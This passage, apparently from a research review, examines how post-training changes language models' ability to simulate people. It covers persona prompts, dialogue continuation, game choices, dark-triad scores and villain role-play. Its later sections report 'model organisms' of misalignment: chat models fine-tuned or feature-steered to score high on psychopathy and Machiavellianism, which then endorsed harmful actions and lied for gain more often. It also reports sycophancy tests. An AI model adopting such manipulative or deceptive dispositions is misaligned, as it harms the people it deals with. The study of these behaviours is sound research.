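Even with long interviews, the base model's personas were less hostile than real partisans. GPT-4o matched the partisans' average hostility about as well as the base model did, but its personas varied only half as much as people do and rarely gave extreme ratings such as "a lot more immoral". This resembles the persona collapse in other chat models. The comparison is confounded, though, because GPT-4o received summaries written by simulated experts and reasoned step by step before answering, which could have made its answers more uniform. The study also did not include GPT-4o's base model.

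Kang and colleagues report improvements of up to 87% in Wasserstein distance. The largest improvement in their three main experiments was 81%, when giving Qwen2.5 72B interviews instead of demographic questions and answers reduced the distance from 0.163 to 0.031. In the same test, interviews improved on Anthology stories by 47%, but in a few other tests the Anthology stories, which are shorter, did better.

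Moon and colleagues (2026) studied decisions about money rather than opinions. In the dictator game, one player decides how to split a sum with another. Real Democrats and Republicans both gave members of their own party about $0.65 more than members of the other party. When prompted with demographic questions and answers, the base model Qwen2.5 72B produced a difference of $1.66 for Democrats and $0.26 for Republicans. With long interviews, the differences were $0.72 and $0.73. The interviews did not always match the human results this closely, but they were usually more accurate for Republicans, who tended to favor their own party too little with the demographic prompts.

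Moon and colleagues also argue that post-training mostly suppresses negative traits. They call this the Lake Wobegon effect, after the fictional town where all the children are above average. If they are right, chat models should have the most trouble reaching the callous and anxious ends of the scales. Their evidence is another group's finding that personas written by chat models hardly mention hardship or social difficulties. But a model that writes cheerful life stories by default could still play a bitter person whose story someone else wrote, and chat models have scored very low in agreeableness on questionnaires.

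### Continuing real conversations

A persona can also come from a sample of someone's speech. In their 2026 dialogue study, Kang and colleagues gave models the beginning of a real conversation and had them write one human speaker's next turn. The conversations came from five collections: Reddit threads, two sets of chats between people and AI models (WildChat and LMSYS), enquiries about hotels and restaurants (MultiWOZ), and trip planning (DialOp). Kang and colleagues list seven pairs of base and chat models but report full results for six.

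The first measure is perplexity, which shows how hard a text is for a model to predict:

PPL = exp( −(1/T) Σ<sub>t</sub> log p(y<sub>t</sub> | c, y<sub>&lt;t</sub>) )

T is the number of tokens, c is the conversation so far and p is the probability the model gave to the token y<sub>t</sub> that came next. A perplexity of 10 means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had to choose among ten equally likely tokens. If a model writes the way people do, it should predict its own replies and human replies about equally well.

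The second measure, MAUVE, compares whole collections of replies. Another model converts each reply into a list of numbers, so that similar replies are close together. The method then groups the replies into clusters and checks whether human and model replies are spread across the clusters in the same proportions. The maximum score is 1. A model loses points if it misses kinds of reply that people give, or if it gives kinds that people rarely give.

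The Reddit results are below.

| Model pair | Base: human text | Base: own text | Chat: human text | Chat: own text | MAUVE, base | MAUVE, chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.2 | 19.3 | 23.2 | 6.9 | 0.97 | 0.69 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 10.7 | 17.2 | 13.4 | 10.4 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 14.7 | 17.9 | 36.8 | 2.9 | 0.96 | 0.41 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 12.9 | 16.5 | 32.2 | 2.8 | 0.97 | 0.77 |
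| Qwen3 8B | 14.5 | 23.3 | 129.9 | 3.8 | 0.96 | 0.75 |
| Qwen3 14B | 13.3 | 21.2 | 86.0 | 3.3 | 0.96 | 0.78 |

Human replies were harder to predict for every chat model than for its base model, and harder than the chat model's own replies. Format could explain part of the huge difference in the Qwen3 chat models, because they normally write out their reasoning before they reply. Base models' own replies were slightly harder for them to predict than human ones, so they write somewhat more erratically than people. The effect of post-training also varied widely, from a small loss in Mistral Small to a severe one in Qwen2.5 7B.

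Base models also gave more varied replies than chat models. Each model wrote eight replies to every conversation, and the Vendi score estimates how many of them were effectively different. On Reddit, the estimates were 6.2 to 6.5 for the base models and 3.3 to 5.1 for the chat models. The score measures variety in what one speaker might say next, not the range of personalities a model can show. MAUVE is also limited as a measure of character. In discussing how to detect simulated speech, Kang and colleagues caution that numerical representations of meaning capture what people say better than how they say it, and so lose much of a speaker's emotional and psychological state.

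The base models' advantage was smaller in the enquiries about hotels and restaurants. The Qwen2.5 chat models scored slightly higher on MAUVE than their base models (0.75 against 0.71 for the larger pair), and their mix of requests, statements and thanks was closer to that of humans. Chat models may do relatively well here because people in conversations with a practical goal behave more like someone following instructions.

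When planning trips, the chat models volunteered their preferences too readily. Each simulated traveller had a private list of preferences, such as outdoor seating because of COVID. When the other speaker opened with "Hi, how are you doing today?", the human and the base model both said they were fine and thanked the speaker. The chat model replied that it was in town for the day and wanted COVID-friendly places with outdoor seating. An automated annotator found that chat models stated three to seven times as many preferences per turn as people or base models did, although part of this difference came from chat models repeating the list's own wording.

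The same habit could explain why chat models exaggerate personality. If a prompt lists "extremely distrustful", a chat model may show distrust at the first opportunity, whereas a real distrustful person would often just say hello.

Neither base models nor chat models simulate ignorance well. Kang and colleagues say base models reproduce typical human mistakes, but less often than people make them. This limits janus's claim that a predictive model can simulate any level of skill below its own.

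### Letting a chat model choose

Base models can drift off the subject and lose track of a speaker's intentions in a long conversation, while chat models are better at noticing that a reply doesn't fit. Kang and colleagues combine the two in what they call a tandem model. The base model writes several candidate replies, and a chat model picks one but may not edit it. In one version, the chat model first plans what the speaker believes and wants. In another, it takes the first candidate that meets every criterion on a checklist.

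The table uses MAUVE to compare a tandem of the base version of Mistral Small and the chat version of Qwen3 14B with each version of Mistral Small alone.

| Conversations | Mistral Small, base | Mistral Small, chat | Tandem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| WildChat | 0.97 | 0.62 | 0.97 |
| LMSYS | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| MultiWOZ | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| DialOp | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.57 |

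The tandem did much better than the base model on MultiWOZ and about as well or slightly worse elsewhere. The gain depended on the choice of models. When the base version of Qwen3 14B wrote the MultiWOZ candidates instead, the tandem scored 0.40, while that base model alone scored 0.71.

In personality experiments, a tandem could keep a character consistent without the Assistant writing the character's words. But the selector can still narrow the range of characters by which replies it picks. If the base model offers one cruel reply and seven mild ones, a chat model biased against cruelty can pick a mild one every time. Kang and colleagues suggest using the selector to filter out harmful content where necessary. Anyone measuring how callous a tandem's characters can be would need to compare the chosen replies with the rejected ones.

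### Prompt format and choices in games

In the dialogue study, the base models received only the transcript, while the chat models also received an instruction to continue as the user. A poor instruction could therefore explain some of the chat models' losses. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, addressed this by testing both kinds of model in both formats.

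The researchers tested 120 pairs of base and chat models from 23 model families on 10,050 decisions that people had made in multi-round games. Each prompt gave the rules and the history up to a decision, then the start of a structured answer for the model to complete. The researchers calculated the probability of each choice from the probabilities the model assigned to the permitted answers, such as "accept" and "reject". They then compared the two models in each pair by how well these probabilities correlated with the real choices.

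| Format for the base model | Format for the chat model | Base wins per chat win |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | Chat format | 9.7 |
| Plain text | Plain text | 5.0 |
| Chat format | Chat format | 5.3 |

The base models' lead shrank by about half when both kinds of model used the same format, but it remained large even in the chat format, which base models never see in training. So format explains part of the gap, and post-training explains the rest. This result is the best available answer to the objection that researchers put chat models at a disadvantage by using unsuitable prompts.

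Chat models were better at predicting some kinds of decision. The table counts wins with each model in its usual format.

| Decisions | Base wins | Chat wins |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining over several rounds | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion over several rounds | 32 | 4 |
| Price negotiation over several rounds | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated matrix games, such as the prisoner's dilemma | 81 | 13 |
| Matrix games played once | 14 | 57 |
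| Choices between two lotteries | 28 | 62 |

In the first round, before the players had any history, chat models also won more often in bargaining (61 to 32), persuasion and negotiation. From the second round on, base models won the bargaining comparisons 82 to 4.

Shapira and colleagues conclude that post-training makes models predict how people ought to behave. In games played once, chat models' predictions were closer than base models' to the Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. People's choices in these games are also fairly close to it. Over several rounds, people retaliate, bluff and return favours, which human raters may not approve of when they rank a model's answers. The persona theories suggest another explanation, that a base model may be better at inferring what kind of player someone is from the history of the game, which after a few rounds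 is a sample of that person's behaviour. In the first round there is no history to infer from. The data fit both explanations, which could both be true.

The researchers also added personas to the prompts, including a selfish one and a fairness-oriented one. With the selfish persona, base models still won 100 of 106 comparisons. But the models were predicting the same human choices as before, so this shows only that the result holds when the prompt wording changes. A test of persona range would measure how much more selfish each model's predictions became.

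Two features of the method limit the result. Base models needed a prompt that ended with a structured answer for them to complete. With looser endings, the share of probability they put on valid answers fell from about 90% to below 10%. The researchers also dropped pairs in which either model put too little probability on valid answers or neither predicted people well, which left 235 of a possible 480 comparisons in the main test. The base models' lead held across a wide range of cut-offs, but it was shown only for models that could do the task.

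### Facts about a person compared with samples of behaviour

A much larger study, *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026), finds the same general advantage for base models but much less benefit from personas. The researchers collected transcripts of hundreds of psychology experiments with 208,021 participants. For three families of models, they measured the probability that each model assigned to every answer the participants gave.

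Post-training made the predictions worse in almost every pair, though the average effects were small, with a Cohen's d of 0.11 for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for those trained to reason. In successive generations of Qwen, the effect of instruction training grew from 0.02 to 0.16, even as the base models improved. Post-training did not make the models' most likely answers more accurate either, so overconfidence does not fully explain the worse predictions.

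Unlike Shapira and colleagues, Binz and colleagues found a loss in every type of experiment. The results may differ because the studies used different measures. A model that correctly predicts which option is more popular but gives it far too high a probability gets a good correlation and a poor probability score.

Binz and colleagues then added facts about each participant in interview form, including age, nationality, education, psychiatric diagnoses and questionnaire results where available. This hardly changed the predictions of either kind of model, with effects between −0.02 and 0.02. The facts did not help even in experiments on child development, where age clearly matters.

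This counts against the idea that a base model can become a particular person from a short description. It does not contradict the results with long interviews, which give far more detail. The transcripts in this study already included the participant's earlier answers, which are probably more useful for predicting that person's next response than the facts in a short description. The studies that report gains from life stories also compare groups of simulated people with groups of real ones, and a method could reproduce the mix of opinions in a population without predicting any individual correctly.

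Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur, a model trained further on human choices from part of the same collection. In experiments it had not seen, it predicted people better than it had before that training, with a d of 0.28. Post-training therefore need not make models less like people, and the loss of resemblance apparently comes from training toward the Assistant's kind of answer.

### Big Five scores from personal descriptions

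None of these comparisons gives a base model and a chat model the same life story and then scores the Big Five in what they write. The closest study is an early one without chat models. In *Identifying and Manipulating the Personality Traits of Language Models*, Caron and Srivastava (2022) tested GPT-2 and BERT, a model trained to fill in missing words. They turned a 50-item questionnaire into sentences such as "I am {blank} the life of the party" and recorded which of five words, from "never" to "always", had the highest probability under the model.

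With no persona, BERT and GPT-2 both scored within 26 percentile points of the human median on all five traits. The researchers then put one completed statement at a time in front of the questionnaire. "I am never the life of the party" lowered extraversion the most. Across all statements, the correlation between the expected and observed changes was 0.40 for BERT and 0.54 for GPT-2.

Some of this was copying, since the model could repeat the word "never" when it reached the same item. Excluding that item reduced the average correlations to 0.25 and 0.40. The model could also have copied "never" into the other items, which would move the score in the expected direction if most items on the scale were scored in the same direction as the statement, and in the opposite direction if they were not. For some statements the correlation was close to −1, which Caron and Srivastava attribute to confusing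 double negatives such as "I never don't like to draw attention to myself".

Free descriptions avoid this problem. The researchers collected 1,119 descriptions that Reddit users had written of their own personalities. Phrases such as "don't like people" tended to lower a model's extraversion score, and swear words lowered agreeableness. In another test, people described themselves and took the questionnaire, and the model then answered it with their description as context. The model's scores correlated with the people's own at up to 0.48. Even these small models could infer some of a person's personality from a paragraph and apply it to new statements. Another 2022 study, *Estimating the Personality of White-Box Language Models*, changed GPT-2's scores by further training instead of prompting, and found that raising extraversion also shifted other traits.

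A correlation of 0.48 does not measure how far the scores moved, and the people who described themselves were not chosen for extreme personalities. A questionnaire may also understate what a base model can do. Kang and colleagues point out that speech in a given style appears throughout the pretraining text, while a questionnaire requires the model to connect that style with how such a person would describe themselves.

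## Dark-triad profiles and villain roles

If post-training narrows the range of characters a model can portray, it should affect callous and manipulative ones most, since they are the least like the Assistant. Chat models score very high on dark-triad questionnaires when prompted to, but they are less successful at writing a schemer's part in a scene. The main test of villain roles used only chat models, so it is hard to tell whether post-training is the cause.

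### Dark-triad scores with no persona

Many published dark-triad scores are default scores, from models that had not been told to show dark traits. In *Evaluating Psychological Safety of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2022) gave the SD3 to one base model (GPT-3) and four chat models. For each statement, they presented the five answer options in all 120 possible orders, took three answers per order and averaged them.

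| | Machiavellianism | Narcissism | Psychopathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (base) | 3.13 | 3.02 | 2.93 |
| InstructGPT | 3.54 | 3.49 | 2.51 |
| GPT-3.5 | 3.26 | 3.34 | 2.13 |
| GPT-4 | 3.19 | 3.37 | 1.85 |
| Llama 2 7B (chat) | 3.31 | 3.36 | 2.69 |
| People | 2.96 | 2.97 | 2.09 |

The paper concludes that the models have darker personalities than people and that safety training did not fix this, since OpenAI's chat models scored higher than GPT-3 on Machiavellianism and narcissism. But GPT-3's scores are all within 0.13 of 3, about what random answers would give. The scoring rules also counted a reply that only repeated the statement as agreement, which a base model may well do. These scores therefore can't show whether post-training made GPT-3 darker.

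The chat models' high scores are not very alarming either. One SD3 statement for Machiavellianism is "Most people can be manipulated", which a kind person could believe. The psychopathy item "Payback needs to be quick and nasty" is harder to agree with innocently. Psychopathy scores fell with each newer GPT model.

Default scores also depend heavily on the procedure. *Quantifying AI Psychology* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gave the SD3 to nine chat models, and six scored below the human average on psychopathy. GPT-4 scored 2.44 on Machiavellianism, compared with 3.19 in the earlier study. That gap is larger than the range of Machiavellianism scores across the models in either study. The two teams worded the task differently and may have used different versions of GPT-4.

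### Prompts that ask for a dark character

The 2024 study by Li and colleagues also used role-play prompts, but it reports their effects only for the Big Five. Its closest prompt to a dark profile is one for low agreeableness, which GPT-4 wrote by reversing a description of an agreeable person. This prompt lowered the nine models' average agreeableness on the BFI to 2.00. Mistral 7B, which had seemed immovable in La Cava and Tagarelli's tests, dropped from 3.33 to 1.00.

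Some of the milder scores probably don't reflect the persona. Llama 3 8B scored 3.22 with a standard deviation of 1.99, which is what a model gets by answering "5" to all nine agreeableness statements, including the reversed ones. The researchers also asked each model how it would react if a housemate repainted its bedroom without permission. Two model judges rated the agreeableness of Llama 3 8B's reply at 2 out of 5. GPT-4 scored 2.56 on the questionnaire but 1 for its reply. Both personas looked milder on the questionnaire than in their writing. However, most people would be annoyed to find their room repainted, so an angry reply is weak evidence of a nasty character.

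A vague request for a dark persona can fail to produce a dark-triad profile. In an early attempt, *Assessing the nature of large language models* (Speed, 2023) asked GPT-3.5 to make up a persona based on negative traits and answer the SD3 as that persona. The persona scored just above the human average on Machiavellianism and psychopathy but well below it on narcissism. It also had extremely low self-esteem on another questionnaire, so GPT-3.5 had apparently made up a miserable person rather than an arrogant one. Speed also tried a chatbot built on a 2020 version of GPT-3 without safety training, but it could not complete the personality questionnaires.

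More specific instructions have much larger effects. *Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs* (Popa, Cola and colleagues, 2026) tested seven chat models with TRAIT, which turns questionnaire statements into about 1,000 everyday situations per trait. Each situation has four possible reactions, two typical of high scorers and two typical of low scorers. A model's trait score is the percentage of its choices that are typical of high scorers. With no pressure to look good or bad, the models chose a moderate number of Machiavellian reactions, fewer narcissistic ones and almost no psychopathic ones.

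The researchers then told the models that they were being assessed for a senior job that involved decisions harmful to employees. This hint raised most models' scores on Machiavellianism and narcissism but had mixed effects on psychopathy. When the prompt explicitly told them to project a "ruthless strategic profile", most models' scores rose by more than 70 percentage points on Machiavellianism and narcissism, and several also rose sharply on psychopathy. By contrast, *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?* (2024), which introduced TRAIT, reported that prompts had limited success in producing high psychopathy. The two studies used different models and prompts, so the reason for the difference is unclear.

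Refusals affect these scores too. In a second scenario, the models had to fake a severe mental impairment for a court. Under the explicit instructions, GPT-4.1 left 37 to 61% of the items unanswered or had its answers filtered out, with the highest share in the court scenario. Its remaining answers showed some of the largest increases of any model. If a model refuses the nastiest situations and answers the rest in character, its score describes only the part of the role it played.

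*Exploitation Without Deception* (Berg and Lulla, 2026) reports the highest SD3 score. The chat model Llama 3.3 70B averaged 2.56 out of 5 across the three traits with no persona, and 4.66 when the prompt described a manipulator who believes that the ends justify the means. The same persona raised the model's score from 1.38 to 4.83 on a 12-item test of everyday choices, such as whether to claim credit for a team's work. As in the nine-level experiment, though, the prompt and the questionnaire use many of the same words.

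A check like this on one model may not hold for another. Kumar, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Shapes Gender Bias in Persona-Conditioned LLM Narratives Across English and Hindi*, wrote descriptions of people high and low in each dark trait and confirmed with the SD3 that GPT 5.2 matched them. The study's 23,400 texts came from six other models, one with only a billion parameters. Texts by dark-triad personas contained more gender stereotypes than those by personas with socially desirable traits, so the descriptions did affect the writing, but this doesn't establish that the smaller models portrayed the traits as well as GPT 5.2 did.

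### The Moral RolePlay benchmark

In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark called Moral RolePlay to test how well language models write a villain's part, which takes more than choosing the villain's answers. They started from 23,191 scenes, many from well-known novels, and had Gemini 2.5 Pro sort the characters into four moral levels. Level 1 is for moral paragons such as Jean Valjean, and level 2 is for well-meaning people with flaws. Level 3 is for egoists, who put themselves first without necessarily wishing anyone harm, and level 4 is for villains such as Joffrey Baratheon.

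The test set has 800 characters, 200 from each level. The prompt tells a chat model that it is an expert actor, describes the character and the scene, and leaves the model to continue the story. A model judge then lists everything that is out of character and rates each lapse from 1 (minor) to 5 (severe). The score is

S = 5 − 0.5D − 0.1D<sub>m</sub> + 0.15T

Here D is the sum of the ratings, D<sub>m</sub> is the highest single rating and T is the number of turns the character speaks. The last term compensates for lapses being more likely in longer dialogues.

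In one scene, Maeve, a fairy queen who lives by charm and deceit, tries to get into the tower of a suspicious king named Erawan. GLM-4.6 had her probe for weaknesses with calculated smiles, and the judge recorded one lapse, a reckless provocation rated 4. Claude Opus 4.1 had her call Erawan an "arrogant fool". The judge gave her a 5 for giving away vital information cheaply and a 3 for her open rage. If Maeve speaks eight times in each version, her scores are:

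- **GLM-4.6:** 5 − 0.5 × 4 − 0.1 × 4 + 0.15 × 8 = 3.8
- **Claude Opus 4.1:** 5 − 0.5 × 8 − 0.1 × 5 + 0.15 × 8 = 1.7

The table shows the average scores of the models tested, along with the makeup of each level.

| Level | Share of characters in the source data | Negative traits per test character | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Moral paragons | 23.6% | 0.01 | 3.21 |
| 2. Flawed but good | 46.3% | 0.4 | 3.14 |
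| 3. Egoists | 27.5% | 2.6 | 2.71 |
| 4. Villains | 2.6% | 4.7 | 2.62 |

Scores fell at every step, but most of the decline came between the flawed-but-good characters and the egoists. Villains scored almost the same whether the prompt told the model to play the role (2.60) or told it that it was the character (2.61). Letting models reason first did not help either (2.57 with reasoning and 2.59 without).

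The overall decline of 0.59 is fairly small. One extra point of severity lowers the score by 0.5 or 0.6, so the average villain has about one more minor lapse than the average paragon. Four fewer turns of dialogue would also lower it by 0.6, so the comparison depends on villains speaking about as often as heroes, or on the turn bonus being exactly right.

### Whether safety training explains the decline

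Yi and colleagues attribute the decline to safety training, which they think suppresses the behaviour needed to play a villain by rewarding honesty and kindness. The average penalty per character trait was 3.41 for negative traits, 3.23 for neutral ones and 3.16 for positive ones. Among villains, hypocritical and deceitful characters had some of the highest penalties (3.55 and 3.54). Claude models, which the paper describes as strongly safety-trained, ranked between 10th and 16th of 18 entries at playing villains, despite being near the top of a leaderboard for general chat.

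Other results in the paper fit this explanation poorly. Loyal characters had higher penalties than cruel ones, though safety training gives a model no reason to avoid loyalty. The penalty for "loyal" was 3.43 even among moral paragons. "Cruel" villains averaged 3.33, almost the same as "kind" characters at level 2 (3.31). Some of the easiest villains were also openly vicious, such as Francis Begbie, the violent bully in *Trainspotting*, who had a penalty of only 1.29.

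The pattern across levels is also odd if malice is the problem. Characters gain about two negative traits from level 2 to level 3 and another two from level 3 to level 4, but the score falls by 0.43 points at the first step and only 0.09 at the second. A filter against harmful content should have its largest effect on villains, who set out to hurt people. The results look more like a difficulty portraying selfishness, which could come from training a model to be helpful.

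The ranking of models is also weak evidence that safety training is the main cause of the drop. If it were, the models with the most safety training should lose the most. Qwen3 Max and DeepSeek V3 did worse on villains than any Claude model. Between levels 2 and 3, Claude Opus 4.1 lost 0.45 points, close to the average, while Qwen3 Max lost 0.65.

The most distinctive failure was that models often replaced scheming with open aggression, as in the shouting match between Maeve and Erawan. A villain who makes threats is no kinder than one who plots, so this isn't the softening that theories of post-training would lead one to expect. Yi and colleagues suggest that safety training penalizes deceptive language more than hostility. That may be right, but scheming is also harder to write, because a schemer needs a hidden plan that stays consistent over many turns and has to say things that serve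 the plan without revealing it. A base model might do even worse, since Kang and colleagues found that base models can lose track of a speaker's intentions in a long conversation. In this scene, Claude may also have been avoiding sexual content, because Maeve tries to seduce Erawan in the original story.

The judge could also be lowering the scores, because a good liar sounds sincere and a judge looking for signs of deceit in each line might mark a convincing lie as out of character. Villains make up only 2.6% of the characters in the source data, so a shortage of them in the training text is another possible cause. But rarity can't explain the largest drop, because egoists are more common in the source data than moral paragons and still score half a point lower.

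### What a matched comparison would need

No study seems to have compared how well a base model and its chat version portray the same villains. Such a comparison would also need good characters, because one model may portray all characters better than the other. For example, with invented scores, a base model might get 2.9 for good characters and 2.6 for villains, while its chat version gets 3.2 and 2.6. The gap would then have grown from 0.3 to 0.6 because post-training improved the portrayal of good characters, not because it suppressed villains.

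Both the base model and the chat model should continue a page of a novel or play in which earlier scenes make the character's nature clear. The chat model should also play the same character in the usual chat format. If it wrote good villains when continuing the text but poor ones in chat, it would still have the ability to write villains, and the weakness would come from having the Assistant play the role. The scenes should be new, because a base model given a chapter of *Les Misérables* may recite the rest from memory.

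Both models should write the same number of turns so that the length bonus doesn't affect the result. Human readers should score a sample without knowing which model wrote it, and the judge should also score villains written by human authors. If the judge marks those down too, some of the decline comes from the judge. Each scene needs many runs to show the spread of scores as well as the average.

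Even a clear difference between the two models would not show that safety training caused it, because post-training also teaches a model to follow instructions and to write in a certain style. To separate these effects, developers would have to test versions of the model from before and after safety training. Rajput and colleagues tried something similar with Big Five profiles and found that removing the safety restrictions from three chat models made little difference.

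### Dark traits from further training and changed activations

Another way to find out what post-training leaves behind is to alter a chat model and see how easily dark traits appear. Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, trained seven chat models further on a small number of answers to dark-triad questionnaires. They then gave them the SD3, which shares no items with the training data, and some moral and strategic choices. (The paper calls the unaltered models "base models", but they are all chat models.)

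All the dark versions scored well above the originals on the SD3. Training on Machiavellian answers had the largest effect:

| SD3 trait | Before | After training on Machiavellian answers | Share of the available room used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machiavellianism | 2.73 | 4.22 | 66% |
| Narcissism | 2.65 | 3.60 | 40% |
| Psychopathy | 2.16 | 3.86 | 60% |

The effects extended beyond questionnaires. Models trained on all three traits endorsed harmful actions in 44% of dilemmas where the harm had little justification, up from 22%. They took an average of 1.44 out of three opportunities to lie for their own gain, up from 1.03. Training on the opposite answers lowered SD3 scores.

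Lulla and colleagues note that psychopathy rose the most and speculate that safety training had suppressed it the most, leaving it "particularly sensitive to small interventions". But psychopathy also started lowest, so it had the most room to rise. As a share of the room each trait had, it rose slightly less than Machiavellianism, so the result doesn't require safety training to have suppressed psychopathy more than the other traits. The training was also not very specific, since models trained on psychopathic or narcissistic answers still scored highest on Machiavellianism, as if they had learned to play a generally bad person.

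Berg and Lulla changed Llama 3.3 70B without training it, by strengthening a few of its internal features while it answered. They got the features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into features that tend to respond to particular kinds of content. They picked one set by comparing the model's activity when it played a dark persona and a kind one, and another by searching the features' text labels for words such as "narcissistic". All scores in the table are out of 5.

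| Condition | SD3 | Dark everyday choices | Callousness | Ability to read emotions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 2.56 | 1.38 | 1.77 | 3.92 |
| Features found by comparison | 3.31 | 2.15 | 3.73 | 3.50 |
| Features found by label | 2.96 | 1.33 | 3.00 | 3.80 |
| Persona prompt | 4.66 | 4.83 | 5.00 | 4.27 |

Both sets of features changed how the model described itself, but only those found by comparison changed its everyday choices. The callous but perceptive profile in the second row resembles that of people high in the dark triad, who tend to understand other people's feelings without sharing them. Everyday choices changed by 0.77 points on a five-point scale. The paper reports this effect as a Cohen's d of 10.62, which is so large because the standard deviation comes from five nearly identical runs of one model.

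In moral dilemmas, strengthening the dark features raised the share of harmful actions the model endorsed from 20% to about 50%. Pushing the same features in the opposite direction, which should have made the model kinder, also raised the share, to between 36% and 40%. Some of the increase may therefore come from disturbing the model in either direction.

The paper's title refers to its finding that the altered model exploited people more but did not lie more. Berg and Lulla suggest that safety training has specifically protected the model against deception. Part of their evidence is a game in which the model sees the payoffs of two options and tells another player which one is better. The model gave the same answers in every condition, including with the persona prompt. But it still recommended the second option when the researchers swapped the payoffs, so it was probably ignoring them,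 which makes the game weak evidence about lying.

The everyday choices are better evidence. Two of the 12 involve deception, such as hiding a car's defect from a buyer, and both stayed at the lowest score, 1, when the researchers strengthened the features. The persona prompt, a short description of a manipulator, must have raised both to at least 3, because its average of 4.83 across the 12 items puts the total only two points below the maximum.

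These experiments make it unlikely that post-training removes dark characters altogether. A few dozen questionnaire answers contain too little information to specify a callous character from scratch, yet they changed the models' choices in situations the answers didn't cover. A short persona prompt had an even larger effect on Llama 3.3 70B. We would expect these results if post-training makes such characters less likely and strong evidence in the prompt can bring them back. Neither study tested a base model, so they can't show how much less likely the characters have become.

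These results also don't show that the models fully recover the characters. To choose a psychopath's answers, a model only needs to know what psychopaths are like, and a chat model needs some of that knowledge just to recognize behaviour it should avoid. In *R²A*'s terms, a model could select the right persona and still fail to realize it in writing, which fairly describes the Maeve who shouts at the king she is meant to charm. The further training probably wouldn't have helped with this, because Lulla and colleagues found that it left their models stuck in the short answer format and less able to follow instructions.

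## Whether a prompted personality changes what the model does

A persona prompt can move a chat model's questionnaire scores across most of the scale, but filling in a questionnaire only requires the model to describe someone. Researchers have also studied what models with personas write, choose and agree to do. Their results conflict, partly because some tasks come much closer than others to naming the prompted trait. Nearly all of this work uses chat models.

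### Traits in posts and dialogues

Serapio-García and colleagues had four large chat models write social media posts from the same 2,250 prompts as in the nine-level experiment. An automated tool then estimated the Big Five traits from the posts. These estimates correlated with the models' questionnaire scores at 0.67 on average, compared with 0.38 in an earlier study of people. The traits in the posts also followed the requested levels, with an average ρ of 0.68 to 0.82 depending on the model. The weakest correlation was 0.47, for openness in Flan-PaLM 540B.

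The models' correlation is higher than the human one mostly because of how the models were prompted, which has little to do with a firmer personality. The same description, such as "extremely anxious", comes before both the questionnaire and the request for a post, so it directly causes both results. The prompts also include extreme levels of every trait, and a wider spread of levels raises the correlation. If the personas differed 2.2 times as much as people do, a correlation of 0.38 would rise to 0.67 even if the posts revealed no more about their writers.

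Writing posts in character is also a weak test of whether a persona changes what the model does, because the model's only task is to sound like the persona. A better test gives the model a task with its own purpose, such as dividing money or answering a user who disagrees, and leaves it to work out what the persona would do.

The traits a model expresses also depend on the rest of the prompt. In *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models*, Nagao, Terao and colleagues (2026) generated 1,080 ten-turn English conversations between GPT-5.2 agents. They prompted one agent to show a high level of one Big Five trait or left its personality unspecified. They also assigned that agent the role of a chat partner, a salesperson or a customer in an electronics shop, and told it to use an emotional style, a rational style or neither. Gemini 2.5 Flash rated the traits in that agent's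 lines. The table shows ω², an estimate of the share of the variation in the ratings that each part of the prompt explains.

| Trait | Trait instruction | Role | Style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.41 |
| Extraversion | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| Agreeableness | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.40 |
| Neuroticism | 0.68 | 0.08 | 0.05 |

For conscientiousness and agreeableness, the style mattered several times as much as an explicit request for the trait. When Nagao and colleagues left the style open, the role also explained more of the variation in openness (0.42) than the trait instruction did (0.25). The salesperson role made all the personalities except the neurotic one look much alike.

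A ceiling effect like the one in La Cava and Tagarelli's tests probably explains part of this pattern, since these prompts also asked only for high levels. A request for very low agreeableness might have had a much larger effect. The ratings come from a model, and a second model judge agreed with them only moderately on agreeableness (r = 0.50).

### Agreeable personas and sycophancy

*The Personality Illusion*, which found that post-training makes questionnaire answers more stable, also tested whether personas change behaviour. The researchers gave 12 chat models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, two personas, one high in agreeableness and one high in self-regulation. They worded each persona in three ways taken from earlier studies and tested it on a behaviour linked to that trait in people.

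For agreeableness, the researchers measured sycophancy, the tendency to adopt a user's opinion, with a test modelled on Solomon Asch's conformity experiments. The model judges a moral dilemma that has no objectively correct answer, then judges it again after a user has stated the opposite view, and the researchers record whether it switches. For self-regulation, they measured risk-taking in the Columbia Card Task, where a player decides how many of 32 cards to turn over, knowing that good cards earn points and bad ones lose them.

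A logistic regression then used the scores to predict whether the model had been given the persona. For self-reported agreeableness the coefficient was 3.95, so each extra standard deviation multiplied the odds that the model had the persona by about 52. For sycophancy the coefficient was 0.03 (p = 0.67), which multiplies the odds by only 1.03. The self-regulation persona gave a similar result, with coefficients of 2.2 to 2.9 for self-reported self-regulation and −0.14 to 0.20 for risk-taking. None of the risk-taking coefficients was significant.

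The paper concludes that persona prompts change how models describe themselves but have little effect on what they do. The gap may be smaller than the coefficients of 3.95 and 0.03 make it look because, as in the paper's comparison of base and chat models, the coefficients don't measure the size of a shift. For example, if a model's agreeableness score were always between 4.1 and 4.3 without the persona and between 4.5 and 4.7 with it (invented numbers), the coefficient would be huge even though the score rose by only 0.4 points.

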